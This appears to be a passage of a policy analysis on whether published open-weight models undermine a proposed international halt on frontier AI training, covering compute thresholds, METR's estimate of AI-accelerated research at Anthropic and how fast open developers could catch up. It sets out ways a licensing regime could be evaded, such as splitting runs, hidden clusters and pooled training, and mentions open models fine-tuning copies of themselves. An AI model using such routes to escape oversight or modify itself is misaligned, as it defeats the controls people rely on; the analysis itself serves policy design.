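A developer can train without telling anyone if the run uses less than 10²² FLOP. For a larger run, the developer must first hand over the training code, the data and an estimate of the total computation. An American and a Chinese inspector at the facility must then approve the run in writing. The developer may use only methods on an approved list. A technical body set up under the agreement can ask for copies of the model during training and stop the run if the model's abilities look worrying.

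The draft defines post-training more broadly than developers usually do. It includes any training of a model that existed before the agreement, such as the continued pretraining that Cursor did. A company therefore couldn't claim the higher limit of 10²⁴ by calling this work pretraining. It could train a new model from scratch on an old model's outputs, which would count as new training, but inspectors would see the data and could refuse to allow it.

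None of the draft's fifteen articles forbids publishing weights, so a developer that had lawfully trained a new model could release it. The draft relies on keeping new models weak and on limiting what people can add to old ones. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit models by ability, but they chose to limit computation because nobody can confidently predict before training what a model will be able to do.

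The proposal describes its FLOP limits as guesses. Any fixed limit would also permit more capable models over time, as training methods improve. The head of the technical body could therefore lower the limits immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it.

### How much training fits under the limits

Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion of its weights for each token. By the usual rule of thumb, training it on a billion more tokens takes

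6 × 32 × 10⁹ × 10⁹ ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

It would reach the monitored threshold after about 52 billion tokens and the post-training ban after about 520 billion. Models that use fewer weights per token can be trained on more tokens before reaching these limits. Someone could train Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which uses about 6 billion weights per token, on about 280 billion tokens before having to report anything.

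Sixteen H100s working at 40% of full speed perform

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP a second.

A hidden cluster of the permitted size would reach 10²² FLOP in about 18 days, 10²³ in six months and 10²⁴ in five years. Scher and colleagues estimate 7.3 days for 10²² and two years for 10²⁴, because they assume 50% utilization and 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs twice as fast as 16-bit. On their figures, the cluster could reach the threshold for the post-training ban, 10²³ FLOP, in about ten weeks.

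The limits are also low in dollar terms. If an H100 costs $2 an hour and runs at 40% utilization, it costs about $14,000 to reach the monitored threshold and about $140,000 to reach the ban. The table applies the draft's rules to several real and hypothetical modifications, and its estimates based on cost use the same assumptions.

| Modification | Estimated FLOP | Status under the draft |
|---|---|---|
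| Fine-tuning a filtered 6.9-billion-weight model on 300 million tokens of biology | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | Legal, no report |
| Fine-tuning Kimi K2.5 for $500 | 3.6 × 10²⁰ | Legal, no report |
| Training K2.5 further, with 0.1% of its original computation | 6 × 10²¹ | Legal, no report |
| Training K2.5 further, with 1% of its original computation | 6 × 10²² | Needs approval |
| Spending $1 million on chips to train any existing model | 7 × 10²³ | Illegal |
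| Composer 2.5 | 9 × 10²⁴ to 3.5 × 10²⁵ | Illegal |

The third row is the most serious problem for the draft. Toolformer's fine-tuning also took about 0.1% of the original computation. If somebody found a new technique that was as effective and took as little computation, they could apply it to K2.5 without telling anyone.

The fifth row shows how much the draft would affect a serious attacker. If the attacker OpenAI imagined spent $1 million on a single efficient run, the run would exceed the ban's threshold sevenfold. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, but even at 10% of full speed the run would total 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which would still be illegal.

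For very large models, memory is a tighter constraint than computation. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. K2.5 has about a trillion weights, so loading it at one byte per weight takes about 1,000 gigabytes. Ordinary training also stores the corrections to the weights and their running averages, which typically brings the total to about 16 bytes per weight. For K2.5 that is about 16,000 gigabytes, or 200 H100s. People can avoid this by freezing the original weights and training a small set of extra ones, which is enough to teach a model a style or a narrow skill but may not be enough for gains like Cursor's. A model with 27 billion weights needs only about 430 gigabytes, so anyone with the permitted sixteen chips could retrain all of it.

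### Would inspectors have found Composer 2.5?

On the higher reading of Cursor's 85% claim, its share of the work on Composer 2.5 was about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 350 times the post-training limit. On the lower reading, it was about 24 million H100-hours. At 10% of full speed, those hours come to

24 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

which is still 86 times the limit.

If the 85% refers only to Cursor's own budget, neither estimate holds. But to stay under the limit, Cursor would have had to use less than 1.6% of the computation Moonshot used to train K2.5. Even with chips running at 10% of full speed, that would have cost less than $600,000. It is hard to believe that a company as rich as Cursor spent so little, so the run would have been illegal on any plausible estimate.

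Whether inspectors would find it depends on the number of chips. Scher and colleagues think it is easy to find a data centre with 100,000 H100s, and probably easy to find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. At 40% of full speed, a run of 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take:

| Chips | Time needed |
|---|---|
| 16 | 173 years |
| 100 | 28 years |
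| 1,000 | 2.8 years |
| 10,000 | 3.3 months |

The lower estimate would cut these times to about a quarter, so 1,000 chips might finish in eight months. A secret project would also need chips for experiments. A group that wanted to repeat Cursor's work within a year would therefore probably need between 1,000 and 10,000 chips. Intelligence services would have a fair chance of finding the site, and the group could lose a great deal of money if they did.

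This applies only where governments enforce the agreement. A company in a country outside it could legally do the same work if it could get the chips. The draft would deny chips to such countries, but Scher and colleagues admit that finding the chips already in circulation would be a challenge even inside the coalition.

### Splitting the work into pieces

The draft limits each training run, but its definition of a run does not address whether successive runs on the same weights count together. Suppose fifty groups trained K2.5 in turn, each using 50 billion tokens and starting from the previous group's weights. Each run would use 9.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, just under the threshold for monitoring. Together they would use 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly five times the threshold for the post-training ban. The contest on Bittensor worked much like this, with each winner starting from the previous winner's weights.

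Counting all training since the agreement began could probably close the gap in the definition, but enforcing that rule would be harder. An inspector who found the fiftieth group would see one small run on sixteen chips, and would need to know where the weights had come from.

Taking turns is slow, though, because each group would need more than two weeks, so fifty would take about 2.4 years. To match the higher estimate for Composer 2.5, the chain would need more than 3,600 runs over 173 years, as long as a single group with sixteen chips would need. The groups could work in parallel and merge their results to save time, but they would then be a pooled training project, which the draft covers in another way.

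Its limit of sixteen H100-equivalents applies to any chips that people have "networked to perform workloads together", wherever the chips are. Each contributor to Covenant-72B needed at least eight B200 chips, which have the computing capacity of about 18 H100s, so each would have broken this rule even before connecting to the others. Pluralis is a harder case because its 330 contributors could use ordinary graphics cards, and no single home would have looked unusual. Together, they did about as much computation in 40 days as 19 H100s would do at 40% of full speed, which put the pool over the limit.

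Both runs used more than 10²² FLOP, so they would also have needed approval from two inspectors at "the training facility". A pool of hundreds of homes has no such facility, so it could not get this approval and would in practice be illegal. The authorities would soon notice an organiser who advertised for volunteers, and many volunteers would drop out once the work was a crime. A small group who trusted one another could keep their training secret, but they would have few chips.

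The draft also restricts decentralised-training research that would help people build superintelligence outside monitored sites. This could slow the development of new methods, but DiLoCo and the compression techniques behind Covenant-72B are already public and, like released weights, cannot be withdrawn.

Reinforcement learning offers a subtler way to split the work. The draft would allow officials to slow the connections between chips in a data centre, so that the chips could run existing models but not train new ones. But generating a model's attempts at tasks doesn't need fast connections. A data centre permitted only to run models could generate the attempts and send them to a small hidden cluster, which would use them to adjust the weights.

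If generating attempts took 80% of the computation, as in INTELLECT-2, a hidden cluster could support a run five times as large as it could manage alone. Inspectors could still catch this, but only if they checked what the chips were computing as well as cables and power use. The draft would let them demand a description of the work and rerun some of it to check, and millions of attempts at the same set of programming tasks would look suspicious.

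### Improvements that involve no training

Better scaffolding does not raise the FLOP count, and the draft's articles and commentary are not quite consistent on whether to restrict it. The articles define frontier methods in a way that excludes prompting, but according to the commentary, the research ban should cover advances in inference algorithms as well as training algorithms. A programmer who invented a better planning loop for an old model could not tell from the draft whether the work was legal.

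A ban on scaffolding would be difficult to enforce. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview many of them and keep track of where they work. But scaffolding is ordinary software that one person can write on a laptop, and Scher and colleagues cite a figure of 47 million professional software developers.

Scher and colleagues worry that a new prompting method might make an old model much better, and they want the technical body to watch for this. The article on testing gives the body authority only over models from declared training runs, which excludes older models. This hardly matters for open-weight models, because the body can download the weights and measure any improvement using public scaffolding. If an old model proved more capable than expected, the body could lower the limits on further training.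 However, it could not undo the improvement, and it would not see software that people kept to themselves.

On current evidence, the gains that a licensing regime would miss in this way are modest, up to about 10 points on the tests compared earlier. Premise 3 is therefore true of scaffolding, but scaffolding alone has not yet produced gains as large as premise 4 requires.

### Laws that target ability

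Lawmakers could avoid some of these gaps by banning an ability regardless of how a system acquired it. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that by September 2026 both the United States and Britain had bills to ban superintelligent AI. The American bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a short summary of the bill that its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, published on 3 September, defines superintelligence to include a system that "can easily be modified" to match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks. The bill would also ban any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. The modification wording comes very close to premise 2, because whether a model meets the definition depends partly on what other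 people could make of it.

The wording about modification may not be in the bill the sponsors introduced on 23 September. In *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, Stan (2026) gives the bill's definition as a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, or one able to destroy or disempower humanity. Stan's account does not mention modification.

The bill had no number when its sponsors unveiled it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes it as unlikely to pass in the Republican-controlled Congress. Unless it becomes law before that Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

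The bill also contains a temporary pause that, unlike the permanent ban, depends on computation. Stan reports that it covers systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations and would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. After that, any company that built or sold such systems would need a charter from the department.

Kimi K2.5, at about 6.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, falls below this threshold. Composer 2.5 exceeds it on both of the earlier estimates if officials add Cursor's training to Moonshot's. If they counted only Cursor's training, the lower estimate would fall just short. An earlier American bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and would not cover Composer 2.5 on either estimate. Thresholds that suit new frontier models can therefore miss the most successful known improvement of an open model.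 MIRI's separate, much lower limit for existing models is better designed to cover such improvements.

The Sanders-Casar bill might cover modified models more effectively through its ban on "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the abilities to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. A ban on an ability also applies to someone who adds it through scaffolding, fine-tuning or a chain of small runs.

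The last of those characteristics could especially affect open-weight models. A closed model normally cannot access its own weights, but an open-weight model with programming tools and a rented chip can download a copy of itself, write a fine-tuning program and run it. AI agents have already improved small models this way. The new department would have to choose between a broad reading of this characteristic, which would already make many capable open-weight models illegal, and a narrow one, which might exempt any system that needed a person to start it.

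A rule based on what a system can do still requires someone to test the system. A company like Cursor could hardly sell a programming model to thousands of customers without officials finding out, and they could then test it. But they cannot test a modified copy of an open model if they don't know it exists. To find that copy, they would need the same information about chips and data centres that MIRI's draft is designed to collect.

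### Who would be liable after a release?

The September summary applies the ban to any "person or entity" that develops or deploys superintelligence, and sets penalties for attempts to get around it. People could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the company.

The easiest case is someone who downloads a lawful model and raises it to the banned level. That person has developed a banned system, even if the original developer did most of the work. American authorities could prosecute Cursor for this because it is an American company, but they would have more trouble prosecuting an anonymous group or a laboratory abroad.

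The original developer's position depends on the words "can easily be modified". Because of them, a developer that published a model just below the line might have broken the law by training it at all. Otherwise, the developer would have a good defence, because somebody else took the last step. The summary does not define "easily", and the cases already described differ widely in difficulty. Fine-tuning K2.5 for $500 is easy by any standard, while spending $48 million on chips is easy for a large company but impossible for almost everyone else.

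The phrase restricts open weights specifically only if the test is what anyone could do with a model. Outsiders can alter a published model's weights, which makes it much more exposed under that test than a closed one. If the test is what the most skilled developer could do, closed models are just as exposed, because the laboratory that made one can modify it more easily than anybody else.

This gets harder over time. Suppose the department approves a model in 2027, its developer publishes the weights, and in 2029 somebody discovers a cheap technique that raises its capabilities to the banned level. The model now fits the definition, although its weights have not changed. The developer could argue that it had approval and no way of knowing. Punishing it would seem unfair and would not recover the copies already downloaded. A website that still offered the files would be an easier target because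 it could take them down. But a court would first have to agree that offering a download counts as deploying a system. Someone who kept the files on a disk would be neither developing nor deploying one.

The summary also gives the department powers that depend on finding every copy. It would monitor frontier systems throughout their life and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Officials could do all of this at one company if the model were closed. They could ask a developer to remove a dangerous ability before publishing a model, but people can often restore such an ability with far less computation than MIRI's draft would require them to report.

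The threat of liability would have most of its effect before publication. A developer that faced dissolution if its model proved easy to modify would keep the weights private whenever the model came close to the legal limit, whether or not the law mentioned open weights. This would deter American companies, but it would have much less effect on Moonshot or Z.ai, whose staff and assets are mostly in China, unless the international agreements that the bill also directs the government to seek came into force.

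## Do closed frontier labs drive the risk instead?

Some people who want a halt think open weights are the wrong target. danielms (2026) makes this case in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, a post on the LessWrong forum. The author discloses working for a company that serves open-weight models, but calls on governments to stop frontier development by force of law, arguing that the companies will not stop by themselves.

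The danger that worries danielms most is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build ever better successors until nobody can contain the result. According to the post, open-weight models are not about to start this process, because they are not intelligent enough and cannot work for long enough at a time. Smaller developers could not use them for it either, because AI research takes enormous amounts of computation. The closed laboratories have that computation, and their unreleased models are far ahead of anything the public can download. Stopping those laboratories is therefore the urgent task, and it does not require a ban on open weights.

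Halt advocates already accept most of this. danielms denies premise 4, but only for the present, arguing that the best published model, even with whatever outsiders can add to it, falls well short of the level *d* that the halt is meant to prevent.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence that a closed laboratory has begun to speed up its own work comes from METR, which also reviewed OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on benchmark scores, computation, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment for the work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

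The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR tentatively guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that share applies to the extra 0.9, AI added about 0.7 to the pace (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72) and everything else added about 0.2. METR was more confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the change. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

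Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other AI developers. If Anthropic is right, its lead comes partly from methods that the developers behind it don't yet have.

Anthropic's own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" is progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic told prospective investors in the autumn that it might soon reach this threshold, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #193*. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks it already has (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). She adds that if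 the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

OpenAI and Anthropic both openly intend to have AI do most of the work of developing AI, with people eventually reading reports on experiments that AI systems designed and ran (Piper 2026, *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*).

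A rule about publishing weights would not affect any of that work, which happens before a model is released. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) summarises an essay in which the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel draws a similar distinction. Dario Amodei had proposed a waiting period, perhaps 60 days, before a laboratory may use a new model to train its successor. Patel wants that period to start only when the public gets the model. He argues that if a developer fears what users might do with a model, it certainly should not let that model build the next one. Patel is discussing public access in general, not the release of weights, but like danielms he considers a laboratory's internal use of a model more dangerous than public use.

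### Why a copy of the weights is not a laboratory

Cotra's explanation of the METR result also helps test the claim that small developers lack the computation for self-improvement. She treats a model's capability as the product of its training computation and the efficiency of the methods. If training computation keeps growing at its usual rate, the methods have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. She uses a range of two to three times.

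Researchers find better methods by thinking of ideas and then testing them, and tests need chips. Cotra assumes, as a simplification, that labour and experimental computation matter equally:

rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × experimental computation).

With the same chips, discovering methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises her estimate to about ten times, because ideas take more work to find once the easiest have been found. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own gain as about twelvefold.

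The same formula applies to someone who downloads a strong open-weight model. A group with AI labour as good and as plentiful as Anthropic's but only 1% of its experimental computation would make discoveries at √0.01, or a tenth, of Anthropic's rate. In practice it would have less AI labour too, because each running copy of a model takes up chips. With 1% of both, its rate would fall to 1% of Anthropic's. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford's guess that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much computation as ordinary users do.

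Open models' lower price makes up for a little of this. In tests by the British government, a long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. One Opus run therefore cost as much as about 71 DeepSeek runs, although DeepSeek did not get as far.

So danielms is probably right about hobbyists and small companies. The claim is weaker for Moonshot AI, Alibaba or a government, which are also followers but own or can rent many chips.

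### How sure is anyone about self-improvement?

METR's own figures are uncertain. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give accelerations from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests the figure may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks that, unlike choosing a research direction, have clear answers.

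People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR found that software developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but the trial is still a reason to discount staff's informal reports of a twelvefold gain.

In April 2026 Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examined a suggestion that AI had made Anthropic's staff four times as productive. It interpreted this strictly, to mean that staff with AI would achieve as much as staff without it who could fit four hours of work into each hour. It called the claim very unlikely in that sense, and said that believing it would radically shorten its forecasts. Cotra's figure of about ten, only seven months later, uses a similar standard.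 Either the help from AI grew very quickly in between, or at least one of these judgements is badly wrong.

Measures of output can mislead too. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic's typical engineer now merges eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, and that in an internal test, its models sped up training code threefold in May 2025 and about 52-fold in April 2026. Yet METR's estimate of overall progress is only about double. That is roughly what one would expect if experiments and the chips to run them limit the pace.

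However, informed sceptics have recently underestimated how much AI speeds up progress. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's central estimate for Anthropic is well above that. His forecast could still turn out close, because METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3.

If the sceptics are right, closed labs are less of an immediate danger than danielms believes, but that would not make open weights more dangerous. A follower trying to reach superintelligence by having AI improve AI would face the same obstacles with fewer chips.

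### How far behind are open-weight models?

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open models lag behind closed ones in carrying out cyberattacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* defines the lag as the time between an open model's release and the release of the earlier closed model that performs about as well.

One part of the study used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. A technically minded novice could do the easiest 18, while the hardest 8 need an expert. Each model had five attempts at each task. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex from February, a lag of four months. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model released five months earlier.

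The other part used simulated networks. The main one, The Last Ones, imitates a company with about 20 computers. An attacker must complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier even when it was released.

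This gives AISI's range of 4 to 7 months. In its internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, AISI had found 6 to 10 months. It considers the simulated networks weaker evidence than the short tasks because there are fewer of them. AISI probably underestimates the open models slightly, since it made no special effort to get their best performance. It also warns that the result does not show whether open developers will match the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

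Later in July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published a joint test of Kimi K3, before Moonshot had released the model's weights. K3 completed an average of 17 steps on The Last Ones and the best American models completed 28.5, a wider gap than K3's lead over GLM-5.2. The institutes also gave the models 41 recent security flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs, and asked for working attacks. The best American models wrote attacks of the most serious kind, which can run any code on the victim's machine, for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while K3 wrote none of that kind.

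K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven of ten for the strongest closed models. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval for K3's success rate is wide, from about 0.3% to 45%. The network also had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The testers called the assessment preliminary and did not convert the results into a lag in months.

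Open models have kept improving since then. In early November, Mowshowitz noted that GLM-5.3 had compromised the Firefox browser. That is a different browser, and probably a different kind of test, so the result can't be used to calculate a lag. K3.1 Pro has overtaken GPT-6 Astra on a broad index, which suggests that open models may be closer to closed ones on general tests than in simulated attacks. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the general lag at about six months and says it has been stable for several years.

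Can the lag be shrinking if, as danielms believes, the closed laboratories are probably pulling away? It can, because a month of frontier progress now contains more than it used to. Take the middle of each of AISI's ranges, 8 months in 2025 and 5.5 in 2026. If the frontier now moves 1.9 times as fast as before, a lag of 5.5 months equals

5.5 × 1.9 ≈ 10.5 months

of progress at the old pace, which is more than 8. With METR's lower estimate of 1.4, the result is 7.7 months and the gap has hardly changed. This mixes a cyber measurement with a general index from one company, so it only shows that the two claims are compatible. METR studied Anthropic and did not measure the distance to open models.

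All these lags are also gaps between public release dates, and a laboratory uses its newest model for some time before releasing it. If it does so for three months, an open model six months behind the public frontier is nine months behind the model the laboratory's own researchers are using.

### What happens to the lag when the leaders stop

A lead measured in months lasts only while the leaders keep moving. Suppose a halt stops the closed laboratories and nobody else. Let *L* be the lag in months when the halt begins, and *r* the followers' speed as a fraction of the frontier's old pace. The followers reach the frozen frontier after

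*L*/*r* months.

Developers six months behind would catch up with the halted leaders in 6 months at full speed (*r* = 1) or 12 months at half speed (*r* = 0.5). With AISI's range of 4 to 7 months for the lag, catching up at half speed would take 8 to 14 months. A halt limited to today's leaders would therefore let another developer reach the frontier in about a year.

AISI's two measurements allow a rough estimate of *r* from before any halt. The middle of the earlier period was May 2025, about 13 months before GLM-5.2. In those 13 months, open models made up 2.5 months of lag. They therefore covered ground that had taken closed models about 15.5 months, and

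*r* ≈ 15.5 ÷ 13 ≈ 1.2.

Closed models covered most of that ground before the acceleration that METR found. The frontier has since become 1.9 times as fast, so the same speed is now only about 0.6 times the frontier's, and a six-month lag takes about ten months to close.

Matching the frozen frontier would still leave the followers short of *d*, however. Let *M* be the remaining distance, measured in months of progress at the old frontier pace, and let *s* be the followers' speed once they have nobody ahead of them. They then need

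*L*/*r* + *M*/*s* months.

The table shows the total when the first part takes six months.

| Speed beyond the old frontier (*s*) | *M* = 6 | *M* = 12 | *M* = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 18 months | 30 months |
| 0.5 | 18 months | 30 months | 54 months |
| 0.25 | 30 months | 54 months | 102 months |

In six of these nine cases, a two-year pause would end before the followers arrived, but in all nine they would arrive before a 20-year halt ended. The followers therefore matter little to someone who wants a short pause, but a great deal to ControlAI or MIRI, whose plans would last for decades.

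### How fast could followers go alone?

Nobody has measured *s*, and no published figure isolates how much of open models' progress comes from distillation. Anthropic evidently thinks distillation contributes a lot. According to *Anthropic posted cringe on main* (Iaso, 2026), a critical summary of the company's position, Anthropic wants governments to act against industrial-scale distillation. It also has a commercial reason to object to competitors training their models on its models' answers.

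A halt on training would not end distillation immediately. If the closed labs could still sell access to their existing models, followers could keep learning from those models until they caught up, so *r* might stay near its present value while *s* fell. If governments also shut down access, followers would still have whatever answers they had saved.

Z.ai and Moonshot achieved much of their progress in the second half of 2026 by giving existing base models more reinforcement learning, which does not require a stronger teacher to distill from. Cursor did the same with K2.5. *s* is therefore unlikely to be close to zero, at least in programming.

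Followers would also lose evidence of what is possible. A company that sees a rival's model do something new can more easily justify spending money to develop the same ability. To go beyond the old frontier, it would have to pay for all the failed experiments itself.

Chips are probably the tightest limit. By Iaso's account, Anthropic argues that without American chips, China has too few advanced chips to build stronger models than the United States, and Anthropic wants the authorities to stop chip smuggling. If that is right, export controls would hold down both *r* and *s*. But a halt that stopped only the leading American laboratories would leave them with many idle chips. Unless the halt controlled those chips too, their owners would want to rent them out. Customers and investors who wanted better models would also turn to the companies that could still make them.

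Followers would also get the kind of AI help that has sped up Anthropic. By the time they matched the frozen frontier, their models would be about as useful for research as the ones METR studied. Cotra's formula implies that, with fewer chips, they would gain less from this help, but not that they would gain nothing.

### Would the halt bind the open developers?

Hedlin noted that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, so the effect of a halt depends heavily on whether China takes part. Under MIRI's draft agreement, China would help lead the coalition, and new training would be limited to less compute than Moonshot used for K2.5. Moonshot and Alibaba would have to stop along with Anthropic and OpenAI. The only followers left would be groups in hiding or in countries outside the agreement, and they would have far fewer chips.

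The Sanders-Casar bill, which danielms supports, would restrict the followers much less. It would not apply to a Chinese company's training in China, and even an American company could train another model like K2.5 without reaching the threshold for the bill's temporary pause. Those terms fit the view that closed labs are the urgent danger, but followers could use the pause to catch up.

Anthropic makes the same point about its closed rivals, saying it would slow down or pause only if other laboratories at or near the frontier verifiably did so too, because a halt by one company would only change who leads. The catch-up calculation supports this position, though it is also a convenient one for a company that does not want to stop. The calculation applies equally to a halt by three companies.

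The calculation does not depend on whether the followers publish their weights. A closed Chinese laboratory six months behind would reach the frozen frontier as soon as an open one would. The rejoinder mainly supports a halt that covers everyone capable of reaching the frontier. danielms could accept that without giving up anything important, since "frontier" can mean a level of ability rather than a list of companies.

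Open release makes a difference in two narrower ways. It lets followers build on one another's models, so the fastest follower can start from the best model any of them has released. And when one follower releases a frontier model, everyone else gets it too, including people the halt cannot reach. If a government persuaded Moonshot to stop a month after such a release, other people would still have the model. For a broad halt, the important releases are therefore the last few before it begins and any after that.

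### Does open release speed up the frontier or slow it down?

Open weights might also affect how much time remains before a halt. The idea that publishing weights brings AGI closer is common enough to have prompted a forum thread about whether it is true (*Sometimes people say releasing model weights is bad*).

Open developers could help closed laboratories advance by publishing their methods. The closed laboratories can study everything that open developers publish, while open developers see only the closed models' answers. But a laboratory that is six months ahead has usually found the main ideas already, so it probably learns most from techniques that reduce computation, which developers with fewer chips have more reason to look for.

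Open weights can also bring new companies to the frontier. Cursor learned to train large models by working on Moonshot's K2.5, and then began training a much larger one from scratch. Without the open weights, it would have had to spend far more to get that experience. One case does not show how often this happens, but this mechanism is clearer than leading labs copying the labs behind them.

The opposite effect comes from lost revenue. If customers can get a nearly equal model for the price of running it, the leaders earn less and can buy fewer chips. In *An open letter to Dario*, Gold (2026) wants a law that would slow the frontier by requiring companies to publish the weights of any model they offer to the public. Anthropic would have to publish Fable's weights on the day it released the model. Gold admits that this would be a real sacrifice for the company.

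The policy writer Dean Ball objects to open weights because of the same prospect, that they could destroy the investment frontier models need. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that his position is inconsistent. If frontier models are as valuable as he says, customers will keep paying for them, and if customers switch to free models, they have decided that the difference is not worth the price.

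This leaves out an intermediate case, in which customers pay extra for the best model only until a free one matches it. A laboratory then has about *L* months to earn back the cost of each model. If the general lag has shrunk as much as the cyber lag, which fell from about 8 months to 5.5, the leading laboratories have lost nearly a third of that time.

There is little sign that competition from open models is holding back frontier companies' revenue. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thinks that fierce competition from open models keeps prices down, but finds that frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026 up to the time of writing. Revenue might have grown even faster without open models, but competition from them did not stop growth from accelerating.

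Gold's law would slow AI development much more, but it exempts models that a company keeps to itself, which matters to anyone who shares danielms's fears. A laboratory could keep its best model private, use it to build the next one, and sell the public something weaker. Investors would have to fund that work, and they might if they expected the result to be valuable enough.

The law would also make a later halt harder. The weights of every public frontier model would already be on the internet when the halt began, so *L* would be zero for those models. Followers would need no time to catch up with them and could put all their effort into covering the remaining distance *M*.

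## Can a halt still work once capable weights are out?

Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reported that K3 finished just behind the best closed models on many tests. Any halt that starts now will begin with weights like these already public.

Whether a halt can still work once capable weights are out depends on what the models can do when somebody runs them. If they are harmless, and would stay harmless whatever outsiders add to them, governments can leave them alone and concentrate on new training. MIRI's draft agreement takes this approach. But if a public model is dangerous to run, a limit on training comes too late for it, and governments would have to control inference as well.

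In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing models were not obviously capable enough for their use to bring superintelligence much closer. That is harder to say now, because METR has since found closed models speeding up research at Anthropic, and K3 is close to such models on at least one relevant test. On PostTrainBench, the test in which AI agents try to improve small open-weight models, the best score in March was 23.2%. K3's download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists scores of 36.6% for K3 and 41.4% for Claude Fable 5. These scores suggest that public models are not far behind closed ones in this kind of work, but improving a small model is a narrow task, so they do not show that K3 could run a research programme.

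### A deadline that depends on the length of the halt

The case against open release is therefore largely about timing. Until someone trains a model that is dangerous to run, governments only have to control training. Once a closed laboratory has such a model, governments also have to guard its weights and supervise its use, but only at the few sites that hold it. Once someone publishes the weights of such a model, governments have to monitor every group of chips that could run it. If open developers stay about six months behind closed ones, governments have about that long after the first dangerous closed model appears before an equally capable one is public.

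The last safe date for publication is earlier than this suggests, because outsiders can improve a model after its release. In the notation used before, published weights are compatible with a halt of *T* years only if

*c* + *g*(*T*) < *d*.

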